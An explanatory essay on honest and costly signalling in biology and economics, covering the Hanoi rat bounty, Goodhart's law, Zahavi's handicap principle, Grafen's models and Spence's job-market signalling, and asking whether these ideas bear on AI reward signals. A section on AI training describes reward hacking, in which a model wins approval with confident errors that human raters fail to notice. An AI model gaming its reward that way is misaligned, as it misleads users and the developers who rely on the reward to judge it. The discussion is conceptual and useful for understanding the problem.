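# Costly and honest signalling in biology, and whether it can keep AI reward signals from being gamed

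## What do animal signals have in common with the scores used to judge people and machines?

Signalling theory is a branch of evolutionary biology that studies how animals and plants influence one another through colours, calls, scents and displays. Much of it concerns how reliable these signals are. A male bird's plumage may show females how healthy he is, but a sickly male would win more mates if he could grow the same plumage, so biologists have had to explain why plumage still carries information. Economists, school inspectors and the engineers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a related problem. They judge people or systems by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal they cannot easily observe, and those people or systems can often raise the proxy without serving the goal.

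### A bounty on rat tails

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague. Rats carried the disease, and they had spread through the city's new sewers. The historian Michael Vann later found about a hundred forms in a French archive that listed the rats killed each day from April to July. He told the podcast Freakonomics that crews of exterminators killed 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. The supply of rats still seemed endless, so the city offered residents a bounty.

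Officials in Hanoi paid about a penny for each rat tail. They did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Tails poured in, but after about three months the authorities noticed live rats without tails just outside the city and found that villagers were farming them. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini, Vann described how people cut off the tails, collected the money and let the rats go to breed, while smugglers brought in more from all over northern Vietnam. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give a slightly different account in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, in which officials first paid for whole corpses and switched to tails when the heaps became a nuisance. They add that when the programme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the city's rat population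 surged.

Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (reproduced in Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Suppose that prices have risen for years in step with one kind of bank deposit, and that the central bank restricts those deposits to restrain prices. Banks can easily devise new types of financial asset, which McIntyre (2000) identifies as the reason for the law, and customers move their money into whatever the restriction does not cover. The old relation between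 deposits and prices then breaks down.

The better-known sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on audit in British universities. It applies far beyond banking and is more absolute than Goodhart's version, which described a tendency. The difference matters for biology, where some measures seem to have stayed useful despite being targets for a very long time.

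### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

John and colleagues argue that cases like Hanoi share a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They describe it in terms of a regulator, a goal, agents and a proxy. The regulator pursues the goal by giving feedback to the agents, and it uses the proxy, which is some output or property of each agent, to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the city government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the residents were the agents and the number of tails was the proxy.

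These definitions are deliberately minimal. An agent only needs to have several ways of producing the proxy, and the feedback must be able to influence which of them it uses. The agent does not have to be a person, or even act, and a regulator does not have to be aware of what it is doing.

Hanoi could hardly have avoided using a proxy, because nobody could count the living rats in the sewers every day, and even a perfect count would not have shown which resident deserved the money. John and colleagues add two more general limits. No regulator can foresee every consequence of its agents' actions, and a regulator that has to choose consistently between options must rank them, which pushes it towards putting very different things on one scale.

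On their account, pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The regulator must give feedback on the strength of the proxy that has consequences for the agents (many commentators think that higher stakes mean more pressure). The system must also be complex enough that agents can raise the proxy without serving the goal. In Hanoi, where the city paid for rat tails to encourage people to kill sewer rats, killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail raised the proxy and served the goal. Blocking a drain to keep rats out of a house would have helped the public but earned nothing. People could also earn the bounty with a tail bought from a smuggler, which did nothing for the public. Because the city paid the same for a tail however the seller had got it, effort moved towards the easiest way to get tails, and some of that effort may have been taken from useful unpaid work. Rat farming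 was worse because it directly added rats. A milder case is the Lincoln Electric company, which paid its typists for each key they struck; some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

It is unsettled how complex a system must be before a proxy fails. John and colleagues conjecture that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the same actions are best for both the proxy and the goal, though they acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing. They also note that pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. A proxy may stay informative while agents inflate it and regulators keep raising the standard, a cycle they call the proxy treadmill. A direct causal link between proxy and goal may also prevent the two from diverging, or the regulator may tolerate some noise.

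### From the peahen to the training run

Peafowl fit the same scheme. A peahen choosing a mate cannot directly see a male's quality, roughly his health, vigour and whatever advantages he can pass on to her chicks, so she judges by his tail. The peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, the tail is the proxy, and matings are the feedback. Peacocks don't have to plan anything. Males whose genes build a more attractive tail leave more sons, so over generations tails evolve through whatever developmental changes make them more attractive. A peahen's "goal" is also shorthand. Peahens behave as if they were seeking good offspring because females who chose badly left fewer descendants.

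A proxy can distort the agents it judges even if none of them games it on purpose. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place; one observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed in this race as the mother's proxy for infant quality, and the newborns' exceptionally strong forearms as an overinvestment in passing her test. A weaker infant that put its growth into its forearms would beat a healthier one that spread its growth evenly. This is their interpretation, but a newborn that must crawl to a teat would need good forearms even without rivals.

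The peafowl mapping assumes that the tail indicates quality, which some biologists dispute. Darwin thought that females' taste for beauty could spread and sustain an ornament whether or not it went with vigour, a process later theorists call runaway selection. If peacocks' tails evolved this way, a feeble male with a splendid tail is a normal result. Biologists who expect ornaments to indicate fitness would have to count the same bird as a case of proxy failure.

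AI training is a third version. In reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, a model produces an output and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The training process takes the place of the regulator, the model is the agent, the reward is the proxy, and the goal is the behaviour the developers intended. Developers who want accurate answers, for example, may have to reward the approval of a human reader. A model can get that approval with an accurate answer or with a confident error that the reader fails to notice, and training makes both more likely. Scoring highly on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is usually called reward hacking.

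| | Hanoi, 1902 | Peafowl | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | City government | Peahens | Training process |
| Goal | Fewer rats | A mate of high quality | The behaviour that developers intended |
| Agent | Residents | Peacocks | The model |
| Proxy | Tails delivered | The male's tail | Reward |
| Feedback | About a penny a tail | Matings | Changes to the model's parameters |
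| Route that bypasses the goal | Farming or smuggling rats | A fine tail on a feeble male | Output that scores well and fails the task |

John and colleagues divide the AI roles a little differently, treating the AI architecture as the regulator and the potential strategies or outcomes it selects among as the agents. That is arguably closer to what happens inside a single model, where reward strengthens some strategies at the expense of others. Treating the whole model as the agent makes the comparison with a peacock easier, but it passes over some awkward differences, including what, if anything, a model loses by sending a false signal. Neither description requires an intention to cheat. John and colleagues credit machine learning with showing that a proxy can fail through optimisation alone.

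### Why receivers might stop listening

Biologists distinguish signals from cues, and a proxy can be either. A signal is a trait or act that evolved, or that someone chose, because of its effect on a receiver. A cue also informs a receiver, but it did not evolve and was not chosen for that purpose. The peacock's tail is a signal. The carbon dioxide in a sleeping mammal's breath is a cue that mosquitoes follow, since mammals don't breathe out in order to influence mosquitoes. A proxy can also change from one into the other. Before the city paid a bounty for rat tails, a severed tail was a fair cue that someone had killed a rat. Afterwards people produced tails for their effect on the officials who paid, so the tails became signals. This change explains a good part of Goodhart's law, because a regulator who rewards a cue gives agents a reason to turn it into a signal.

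An honest signal tracks a hidden quality well enough for receivers to gain by responding to it. The signaller need not be sincere, and the signal need not be perfectly accurate. Honesty is easy to understand when signaller and receiver want the same outcome. A honeybee whose dance directs her nestmates to flowers, for example, has little to gain from sending them the wrong way. Peafowl have a conflict of interest, because a feeble male gains from mating with a female who would have better offspring with another male. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that reliable signals are particularly puzzling when interests conflict and deception is both possible and profitable.

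Some invented numbers show how quickly the trouble starts. Suppose that half the males in a population are vigorous and half are feeble, and that a female raises four chicks with a vigorous male and two with a feeble one. If she mates at random she raises three on average. Now suppose that only vigorous males have long tails, and that searching for a long-tailed male costs her the equivalent of half a chick. Searching brings her 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 chicks, so choosy females leave more offspring and the preference spreads. Next, let a share *q* of the feeble males grow long tails too, at no cost to themselves. The vigorous share among long-tailed males falls to 1/(1 + *q*), and a choosy female can expect

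2 + 2/(1 + *q*) − 0.5

chicks. This is more than three only while *q* stays below one third. Up to that point the cheats are a nuisance and the signal is still honest, because females still do better by heeding it. But nothing in the example holds *q* at a third. Any feeble male gains from a long tail for as long as females prefer one, so *q* climbs towards 1, where a choosy female can expect only 2.5 chicks. Females who ignore tails now do better, and the preference dies out.

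Game theorists describe such outcomes in terms of equilibrium, a state in which no signaller or receiver can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so a receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so it carries no information. The two types of male in the example began with different tails, but this was not an equilibrium, because any feeble male could do better by growing a longer one. The example ends in a pooling equilibrium, where every male has a long tail and females ignore tails. Strathern noticed much the same loss of information in British universities. In a passage reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, she observes that the more everyone is expected to get a good examination result, the less well it distinguishes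 one student from another.

Not all animal signals have become worthless through exaggeration. Penn and Számadó point out that deception is common but that many signals are reliable, including conspicuous male ornaments that give females good information about condition, health and social status. Where a signal is worthless, some receivers may simply be slow to stop responding to it. John and colleagues warn that equilibrium models implicitly assume an unchanging world, and that proxy failure may be easiest to find where correction has not yet happened, as in a firm whose staff have discovered a trick that has not yet hurt it in the market. Such a delay could explain why receivers heed a worthless signal for a while, but it is a poor explanation for preferences that have lasted a great many generations, when females in each would have gained by dropping them. For receivers to keep responding,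 something must either prevent weak males from growing long tails or make a long tail do them more harm than good, and biologists have disagreed for fifty years about what it is.

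## Why did Zahavi think that waste makes a signal believable?

In 1975 the Israeli ornithologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's long tail is believable because it harms the male who grows it. A feeble male could grow one too, but he would probably not live long enough to show it to a peahen. Zahavi called this the handicap principle. In its full form, it holds that signals are reliable because they are wasteful to produce. Zahavi had only talked about the idea at meetings before John Maynard Smith, a British biologist known for applying game theory to evolution, persuaded him to write it down. Maynard Smith told that story in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*. He also published one of the first models against the idea.

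### A tail as a survival test

In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) began by doubting that runaway selection alone could sustain a preference for ornaments. Females judge males by voice, colour, movement and form all at once. If one of these traits became exaggerated and lost its link with quality, a female who still relied on it would end up with a worse mate than one who ignored it. Zahavi concluded that a lasting preference must help females find better males.

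He then argued that any ornament shaped by such a preference has to be harmful. Before females had a preference, natural selection had already brought the tail to roughly the best length for survival, so a preference for longer tails could only push it away from that length. Darwin and the geneticist Ronald Fisher had noticed this conflict and treated it as a by-product of mate choice, whereas Zahavi thought the harm was what made the choice worthwhile.

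The peacock was one of Zahavi's examples. Bright feathers make a male easier for predators to see, and long ones make it harder for him to escape or even move about. A peacock that reaches breeding age with such a tail has therefore passed a test, which is harder the longer the tail. Most low-quality males with very long tails die before then, so the average quality of the survivors rises with tail length. Zahavi saw this as a simple way to rule out bluffing. If long tails merely happened to occur in males with good genes, mutation or the reshuffling of genes could separate the two, but a male cannot inherit having survived with a long tail.

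Zahavi admitted that a peahen would do better with an equally good male who had no such tail. She cannot pick that male out, though, so she accepts a hampered mate to be surer of his quality. The preference benefits her only while this assurance outweighs the burden on her mate and her offspring.

The zoologist Richard Dawkins replied that by this logic selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. *Mate Selection* contains a partial answer in its proposal that the handicap should test something that matters in the life of the species. Kittiwakes, for instance, fight ferociously over central places in their cliff colonies while well-protected sites are empty. Zahavi suggested that the fights had become a test of the ability to compete for food, an ability these birds need. He offered such explanations as possible interpretations of known facts and said that they did not prove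 the principle.

### The cost of being noticed and the cost of being believed

Every signal costs something, such as the energy a bird uses to be heard, so cost alone does not distinguish Zahavi's idea from the ordinary view that animals use the energy they need. Biologists call the cost of getting a message across the efficacy cost, and any additional cost that is supposed to guarantee honesty the strategic cost. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) reports that Maynard Smith and David Harper used this distinction to define a handicap as a signal that can be trusted because it costs more than is needed to get the message across.

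Zahavi had the same contrast in mind in 1975. Many alarm calls seem to have evolved to save energy and to give predators little help in finding the caller. But warblers sing in the open, and males of some species dance every day on the same open ground. Zahavi thought they took this extra risk to show how much danger they could survive, not just to announce where they were.

Zahavi also applied the idea outside courtship. When a predator is near, some antelopes and gazelles leap high into the air instead of running away, a behaviour called stotting. In Web of Stories' *Struggling with Amotz Zahavi's verbal model of 'stotting'*, Maynard Smith explained how Zahavi would interpret it. The leaps slow the animal down, so only a fast one can make them and still escape, while a feeble one has to run as hard as it can. A predator that gives up on a stotting gazelle would save itself a futile chase.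 The gazelle's display is therefore meant for the predator, whereas the peacock's tail is meant for the peahen and predators only make it dangerous to have. Maynard Smith thought that this explanation of stotting might well be right. Nur and Hasson, who later modelled it, conceded that nobody had the measurements needed to say how well stotting deters a predator.

Strategic cost is distinct in theory but hard to identify in a real animal. Penn and Számadó point out that nobody has proposed a way to measure it. If a peahen judges a male by how much he has invested in his tail, the whole investment conveys the message, and there is no obvious surplus to count as strategic cost. A biologist who finds that a tail is costly has therefore not yet shown that any of the cost is there to guarantee honesty.

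### What the offspring inherit

Maynard Smith (1976), in *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle*, found a more immediate problem. If a female chooses a long-tailed male for his good genes, her offspring also inherit his genes for a long tail. Her sons will have to carry that tail, but her daughters will not, since peahens do not grow long tails. It was not obvious whether the benefit of the good genes would outweigh the burden on her sons, so he built a model.

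Three genes matter in the model. One makes an animal of either sex vigorous or feeble, another gives males a long tail, and the third makes females mate only with long-tailed males. Feeble genes cut survival by a fraction *s*. A long tail cuts a vigorous male's survival by a fraction *t* and a feeble male's by *u* times as much. The right-hand column gives an example with invented values.

| Male | Relative chance of surviving to breed | Survivors per 100 if *s* = 0.5, *t* = 0.2, *u* = 3 |
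|---|---|---|
| Vigorous, short tail | 1 | 100 |
| Vigorous, long tail | 1 − *t* | 80 |
| Feeble, short tail | 1 − *s* | 50 |
| Feeble, long tail | (1 − *s*)(1 − *ut*) | 20 |

If equal numbers of each kind are born, 80% of the long-tailed survivors are vigorous, against 67% of the short-tailed ones. The test works here only because the tail reduces feeble males' survival by a larger proportion. With *u* = 1, it would reduce both kinds' survival by a fifth, leaving 80 vigorous and 40 feeble long-tailed males, and the vigorous share would be 67% for long and short tails alike. A female therefore learns nothing about a male's vigour from a burden that reduces every male's chance of survival in the same proportion.

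In a simple model, each parent carries one copy of each gene and passes it on half the time. A choosy female's mate has an 80% chance of being vigorous, compared with 72% for a random mate. Each chick inherits only half of its father's genes, so this 8-point advantage shrinks to 4 points among her offspring. Her mate certainly has a long tail, while a random mate has one only 40% of the time, so 75% of her sons grow long tails, compared with 45% of the sons of a female who mates at random. About 87 of every 100 daughters survive instead of 85, but only about 70 of every 100 sons survive instead of 74. The choosy female therefore loses more through her sons than she gains through her daughters.

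Different numbers can reverse this for a while. If the tail reduced survival by only 1% in vigorous males but by half in feeble ones, the choosy female would have a slight advantage in the first generation. In another early model, published in 1976, Davis and O'Donald found that any such advantage soon disappears. One reason is that female choice spreads good genes, which leaves fewer feeble males to avoid.

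Maynard Smith simulated his model on a computer, starting with the choosy gene at a frequency of 0.001. He tried a wide range of values for *s*, *t* and *u*, and both the choosy gene and the long-tail gene always declined. When he started with choosy females at a frequency of 0.2 and set *u* = 1, choosiness and long tails both spread if the tail reduced male survival by 20% or less, and both declined if it reduced survival by 30% or more. But a tail with *u* = 1 does not indicate vigour. It spread because there were already enough choosy females to give long-tailed sons extra mates. This is Fisher's runaway process, which works best when the ornament does not reduce survival.

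The principle did work in the model when sons did not inherit their father's tail length and *u* was above 1. Females then benefited from the test without having sons burdened by long tails. Maynard Smith thought it was special pleading to assume that sons inherit their father's vigour but not his tail length. His objection is much weaker for stotting, since a predator that heeds a gazelle's leaps has no offspring with the gazelle that could inherit the handicap.

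### Which males carry the handicap?

In the 1976 models, a male with the gene for a long tail grew one, however feeble he was. Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, replied that real ornaments rarely work like this. Almost every male of a species has the ornament, and its size depends on his phenotype, meaning his actual body and condition rather than his genes. Young, weak and non-breeding deer grow smaller antlers or none. Zahavi added that a handicap of the same size probably burdens a high-quality or experienced male less than a poor one. If a mutation makes a male's ornament too large for his condition, the extra burden removes him from the population. Males whose ornaments suit their condition bear only a small burden, so the handicap can work "with a very small cost".

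Zahavi presented the letter as a defence of the 1975 principle, but it describes a different mechanism. The literature that followed used one name for at least three:

- A **fixed handicap** is a tail that every male with the gene grows in full. It becomes informative only after feeble males have died of it. This is the usual reading of Zahavi's 1975 paper, and the one that Maynard Smith's model tested.
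- A **conditional handicap**, in a definition that Maynard Smith gave in the 1980s, is an all-or-nothing ornament that only good males develop. A feeble male with the gene stays plain.
- An **adjusted handicap** is one that each male grows in proportion to his condition, as Zahavi described in 1977. It is informative even before any male has died.

The labels in the literature do not match these neatly. *Sexual Signalling in an Artificial Population* (Noble, 1999), for instance, uses "conditional" for an adjusted handicap. In Noble's computer simulation, a male's tail length is the length written in his genes multiplied by his viability, so a male with half the maximum viability grows a tail half as long as his genes specify. Noble also describes a "revealing" handicap, which all males grow to full length but only healthy ones can keep intact against predators and parasites. Biologists later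 stopped classing revealing handicaps as handicaps, because a male whose tail is visibly damaged has no way to cheat.

Stotting makes sense only as a conditional or adjusted handicap. If every gazelle with the gene leapt regardless of its condition, a predator would learn from a leap only that the gazelle had so far survived leaping. Maynard Smith's example of a feeble antelope that does not dare to leap at all illustrates a conditional handicap.

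Some later models still went against Zahavi. Kirkpatrick (1986) analysed several, including versions in which the ornament depended on the male's condition, and concluded that "the handicap mechanism does not work". Pomiankowski objected that Kirkpatrick had needlessly assumed that inherited differences in viability disappear quickly. In his own 1987 paper, *Sexual Selection*, he found that a handicap could exaggerate tails and preferences if it revealed good genes directly, or if its cost and the effect of good genes did not simply multiply (in Maynard Smith's terms, if *u* was not 1). Even then, the handicap could not make a preference spread while the preference was rare.

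Noble's simulation suggests that the fixed handicap may also work under some conditions. He assumed that new mutations tend to lower viability, so there were always some feeble males worth avoiding, and that ornaments cost feeble males more. Female preferences for ornaments evolved even though they lowered the females' own survival, and over part of the range of costs, ornament size was modestly correlated with male viability. Having sons who inherit the tail is a serious drawback, as the early models showed, but whether it prevents the handicap from evolving depends on the modeller's assumptions about mutation and how the costs combine.

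Maynard Smith later gave a simpler account of what had gone wrong. In Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle in sexual selection*, he recalled that his model had made the signal cost good and poor males the same, because he did not think that Zahavi had said otherwise. This doesn't quite match his own paper, since a value of *u* above 1 makes the tail costlier for feeble males. His equations left out any way for a feeble male to grow a shorter tail. Zahavi didn't help him find this gap. Maynard Smith said that the two men spent a weekend trying to sort out their disagreement, and that by the end neither had understood a word the other had said.

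### From a small cost to compulsory waste

In Zahavi's 1977 version of the principle, honest males lose little by signalling, but he later widened the principle and put more weight on waste. In a 1997 book, he and his wife Avishag claimed that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". They argued that a separate process, signal selection, shapes signals and favours waste, whereas ordinary natural selection favours efficiency. Zahavi's *The fallacy of conventional signalling* (1993) extends the demand for investment to almost all signals, including chemical signals between the cells of one body, but not to human speech. Requiring proof of honesty between those cells is surprising, since he accepted that they have no conflict of interest.

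The economist Thorstein Veblen had made a similar argument about people in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He thought the rich buy useless luxuries because only they can afford to waste money, so the waste is good evidence of wealth. Penn and Számadó note that he never explained why the rich do not buy useful things that the poor could not afford either. Similarly, if peacocks must use a lot of resources to be believed, it is unclear why they should use them on something useless.

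The 1977 letter contains the beginnings of an answer that doesn't require waste. Suppose that a long tail brings any male two extra chicks, but a vigorous male loses the equivalent of 0.1 chicks by growing it and a feeble male loses three. Feeble males do better without the tail, so only vigorous males grow it and peahens can rely on it, although those males give up almost nothing. Feeble males stay honest because they would lose more than they gained by cheating. Penn and Számadó regard this as a sound hypothesis that has nothing to do with handicaps, and *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) explains honesty by trade-offs instead of costs. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) took its conditions from the same passage of the letter, but presented the result as a vindication of Zahavi's principle, including waste, and most biologists came to accept it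 as one.

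## What did Grafen's models prove?

Grafen, a zoologist at Oxford, showed that signals can stay honest even when every signaller is free to exaggerate, as long as exaggerating is a worse trade-off for low-quality signallers than for high-quality ones. Economists already had a version of this idea about job applicants, which is easier to start with because it needs only two types of signaller.

### Why employers might pay for a useless education

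Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education. The employer cannot see how productive an applicant is and may take a long time to find out after hiring. Even if education adds nothing to anybody's productivity, it can still inform the employer when studying costs productive people less, in money, time and effort, than it costs unproductive ones.

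Suppose, using invented numbers, that receivers judge anyone who sends a certain signal to be good, and that this judgement is worth 10 to the signaller, whether or not the signaller is good. A signaller then sends the signal if it costs them less than 10.

| Cost to good type | Cost to poor type | Good type's net gain | Poor type's net gain | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | −2 | Only the good type |
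| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Neither |

Receivers can trust the signal only when the costs are 3 and 12, because the reward of 10 then lies between the two types' costs. At a uniform cost of 5 everyone sends it, so receivers learn nothing from it and will sooner or later stop rewarding it. At a uniform cost of 12 nobody sends it, so a high cost does not guarantee an informative signal. Biologists and economists use the term differential cost when the same signal costs a poor signaller more, relative to what it gains, than a good one.

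In Spence's example, unproductive workers are worth 1 to the employer and productive ones 2. A quantity *y* of education costs an unproductive worker *y* and a productive one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y** of education and 1 to everyone else. Unproductive workers don't get the education if 2 − *y** is less than 1, and productive workers do if 2 − *y**/2 is more than 1, so any *y** between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. The employer then finds that the educated workers are productive and has no reason to change the rule.

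Honest signalling can leave both kinds of worker worse off. If the two kinds are equally common and nobody can tell them apart, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5 units of education, unproductive workers earn 1 and productive ones keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts people no better and only takes up more of the productive workers' time. Spence also found equilibria in which education carries no information. If employers think that anyone with less than 0.4 units is unproductive and that anyone with 0.4 or more is average, both kinds of worker get 0.4 units.

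Differential cost alone is also not enough. Spence pointed out that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, productive workers could not use it to stand out. One unit would cost too little to deter less productive workers, and three would cost even a productive worker more than the extra pay.

### A tail of any length

Grafen let quality and advertising vary continuously, because peacocks differ in quality by degrees and can grow tails of many lengths. Each male has a quality *q*, which he cannot change and females cannot see, and a level of advertising *a*, such as the length of his tail, which females see perfectly. A male strategy is a rule for how much to advertise at each quality, and natural selection can change this rule. A female strategy is a rule for turning *a* into an estimate *p* of the male's quality.

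A male's fitness, *w*(*a*, *p*, *q*), depends on how much he advertises (*a*), females' estimate of his quality (*p*) and his true quality (*q*). It falls as he advertises more and rises as females' estimate improves. The change in fitness from a little more advertising is *w*₁, which is negative, and the change from a slightly higher estimate is *w*₂, which is positive. The ratio −*w*₁/*w*₂ is the improvement in females' estimate, per unit of extra advertising, that would just make up for the lost fitness. Grafen's condition is that this ratio must fall as true quality rises. (He states it equivalently as *w*₁/*w*₂ increasing with *q*.) The ratio may be lower for high-quality males because advertising harms them less, or because they gain more from being well thought of.

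To see why this produces honesty, suppose that females read tails by a rule *P*(*a*). A male who lengthens his tail slightly loses *w*₁ and gains *w*₂ times the slope of the rule, *P*′(*a*). He has no reason to lengthen or shorten it where

*w*₁ + *P*′(*a*) × *w*₂ = 0.

The females judge correctly only if the male who stops at length *a* has quality *P*(*a*). Grafen worked backwards from that condition. At each tail length, he took a male of the quality the rule assigns to that length and found how much perceived quality the male would have to gain, per unit of extra tail, to offset the harm of growing it. He set the slope of the rule equal to that amount. These slopes determine the whole curve, starting from the worst male with the shortest tail.

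A different male with the same tail length gains by growing a longer tail if he is better than the rule says, because the extra length harms him less than the females' response benefits him. If he is worse, the extra length harms him more than it benefits him, so he gains by growing a shorter tail. Every male therefore does best at the length that matches his quality. Females who follow the rule judge every male correctly, and neither sex can do better by changing alone.

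The condition also explains an earlier result from Maynard Smith's model, in which females could learn nothing about a male's vigour from a tail that cut every male's survival by the same proportion. In Grafen's model, quality cancels out of the ratio for such a tail, so the ratio is the same for good and poor males and no honest equilibrium is possible.

Grafen then proved the converse, which he considered more important. He assumed that a signalling equilibrium exists, that better males advertise more, and that males benefit when females estimate their quality to be higher. It follows that females' estimates are correct, that extra advertising reduces a male's fitness, and that it does so less for better males. The first result is almost immediate, because if advertising always increases with quality, females only have to learn which level of advertising corresponds to which quality. The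 two results about fitness are more substantial, and they are why Grafen thought he had vindicated Zahavi.

### What happens to a bluffer

Grafen illustrated the proof with a particular fitness function:

*w* = *pʳ* × *qᵃ*

Here *q* is a male's chance of surviving to breed with the shortest tail, at *a* = 1. Since *q* is less than 1, raising it to a higher power lowers it, and lowers it more steeply for a poor male. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to *pʳ*. The exponent *r* measures how picky females are, roughly as if each chose the best of *r* + 1 males. At equilibrium a male of quality *q* advertises at

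*A*(*q*) = 1 + *r* × ln(ln *q*₀ / ln *q*),

where *q*₀ is the quality of the worst male. With *r* = 1 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a male of quality 0.5 advertises at 2.20 and a male of quality 0.9 at 4.08. The table gives each male's fitness if he grows his own tail or somebody else's.

| Male's true quality | *a* = 1 (females estimate 0.1) | *a* = 2.20 (females estimate 0.5) | *a* = 4.08 (females estimate 0.9) |
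|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.397 | 0.585 |

If a male of quality 0.5 grows the longest tail, females will take him for the best male. He then gets 1.8 times as many mates if he survives, but his chance of surviving drops from 0.22 to 0.06, so his fitness halves. The same tail reduces the best male's survival only from 0.90 to 0.65. Growing too short a tail also lowers fitness, and a male of quality 0.9 with a middling tail loses about a third of his.

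How much each male advertises depends on the quality of the worst male, *q*₀. If *q*₀ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, every male already in the population advertises 0.69 more, even if the new, feebler males are very rare. Each male has to grow a tail long enough that a slightly worse male would not copy it, so he needs a longer tail when there are more grades of male below him. As *q*₀ approaches zero, advertising increases without limit.

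When females are pickier, a better male can be less likely to survive than a worse one. With Grafen's values of *r* = 3 and *q*₀ = 0.2, a male of quality 0.44 grows a tail that leaves him only an 8% chance of surviving to breed. The worst male, with the shortest tail, has a 20% chance, but by Grafen's formula his fitness is less than a quarter of the other male's. Survival rises again among the best males, so a field study could find that longer tails go with either better or worse survival, even when all the signals are honest. Grafen warned that a negative correlation between ornaments and survival is a poor test of whether ornaments are costly.

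In these calculations the female prefers a male of high quality, regardless of how his tail affects his survival. Maynard Smith had objected that she should care about this effect, because her sons inherit the tail. Grafen therefore analysed a second version, in which females prefer males whose survival is high even after the tail's effect is included. An honest equilibrium still exists. He described its advertising as less extreme, which is only partly true of his own example. With *r* = 1 and *q*₀ = 0.1, the male of quality 0.5 advertises at 1.82 instead of 2.20, but the male of quality 0.9 advertises at 4.67 instead of 4.08. A companion paper, also from 1990, added the genetics that both versions lack.

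### What Grafen had to assume

Grafen assumed that male quality varies without gaps. If no males had qualities between 0.5 and 0.7, some tail lengths would never occur, and the model would not determine how females should read one that did. For a single trait, he avoided this problem by assuming that females misjudge lengths slightly, so they read an unfamiliar tail as the nearest familiar one. The same argument explains why the worst male has the shortest tail. If his tail were longer, he could trim it slightly without females noticing, and he would benefit from trimming it further until it was so short that it upset his balance. For two traits, such as the length and breadth of a tail, Grafen said that game theory alone gives no answer.

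Grafen also assumes that receivers see advertising without error and that selection has already tuned how they interpret it. The game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out to him that females in the model take no action. They form an estimate of the male's quality, and his fitness depends on that estimate through a fixed function. In a real population that function could change. If advertising kills many males, the survivors become harder to find, so females have to be less choosy and a high estimate is worth less to a male than before. The companion paper deals with this in one specific case. The proof also doesn't cover a cost that changes over time, for instance because longer tails become easier to grow.

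The proof applies only to signallers who gain from being overrated. Grafen called their signals persuasive and excluded signals between animals that want the same outcome, such as honeybees of one hive that share both parents. He expected those to be cheap and clear. He thought the model could fit persuasive signals such as a red deer stag roaring at a rival, a nestling begging for food or an antelope leaping in front of a lion, but he presented these as coherent possibilities that had to be tested against evidence.

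Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that proving an honest equilibrium exists does not show that honesty will evolve. They add that such games have infinitely many honest equilibria. The games also have uninformative equilibria, as Spence's job market does. Suppose every peacock had the shortest tail and every peahen ignored tails. A male with a slightly longer tail would bear the cost and gain nothing, and a female who started to look at tails would see no differences. Grafen's converse result does not rule out this equilibrium because it assumes that better males advertise more.

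Even where signalling is honest, the condition concerns marginal cost, the extra cost of a little more signal, and does not give an honest male's total cost. Penn and Számadó complain that many researchers nevertheless measured absolute costs, often using energy as a stand-in for fitness, while very few tried to test Grafen's model. They also argue that Grafen's model is not a handicap model. Grafen did describe honest males as bearing greater costs than they needed to, and the costs in his example are high. But *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, a later extension that Grafen co-wrote, allows honest signals that cost almost nothing at equilibrium.

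### Some cheats can stay

In Grafen's main model no male cheats, because how much a tail of a given length harms a male depends only on his quality. He noted that this changes if advertising harms some males less than others of the same quality. Females cannot tell these males from better ones with the same tail, so they have to treat both alike.

The example of choosy females from the first section shows how such a mixture can last. Half the males were vigorous. Suppose a long tail brings a male two extra chicks but loses most feeble males three, while one feeble male in ten lives where there are few predators and loses only one. Only that tenth of feeble males will grow long tails, because the rest would have fewer chicks if they did. About 91% of long-tailed males are then vigorous, and a choosy female can expect 3.32 chicks, compared with 3 if she mates at random. The preference therefore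 lasts even though some males gain by deceiving her. It would collapse if more than a third of feeble males lived where there were few predators, because choosiness benefits females only while fewer than a third of feeble males have long tails.

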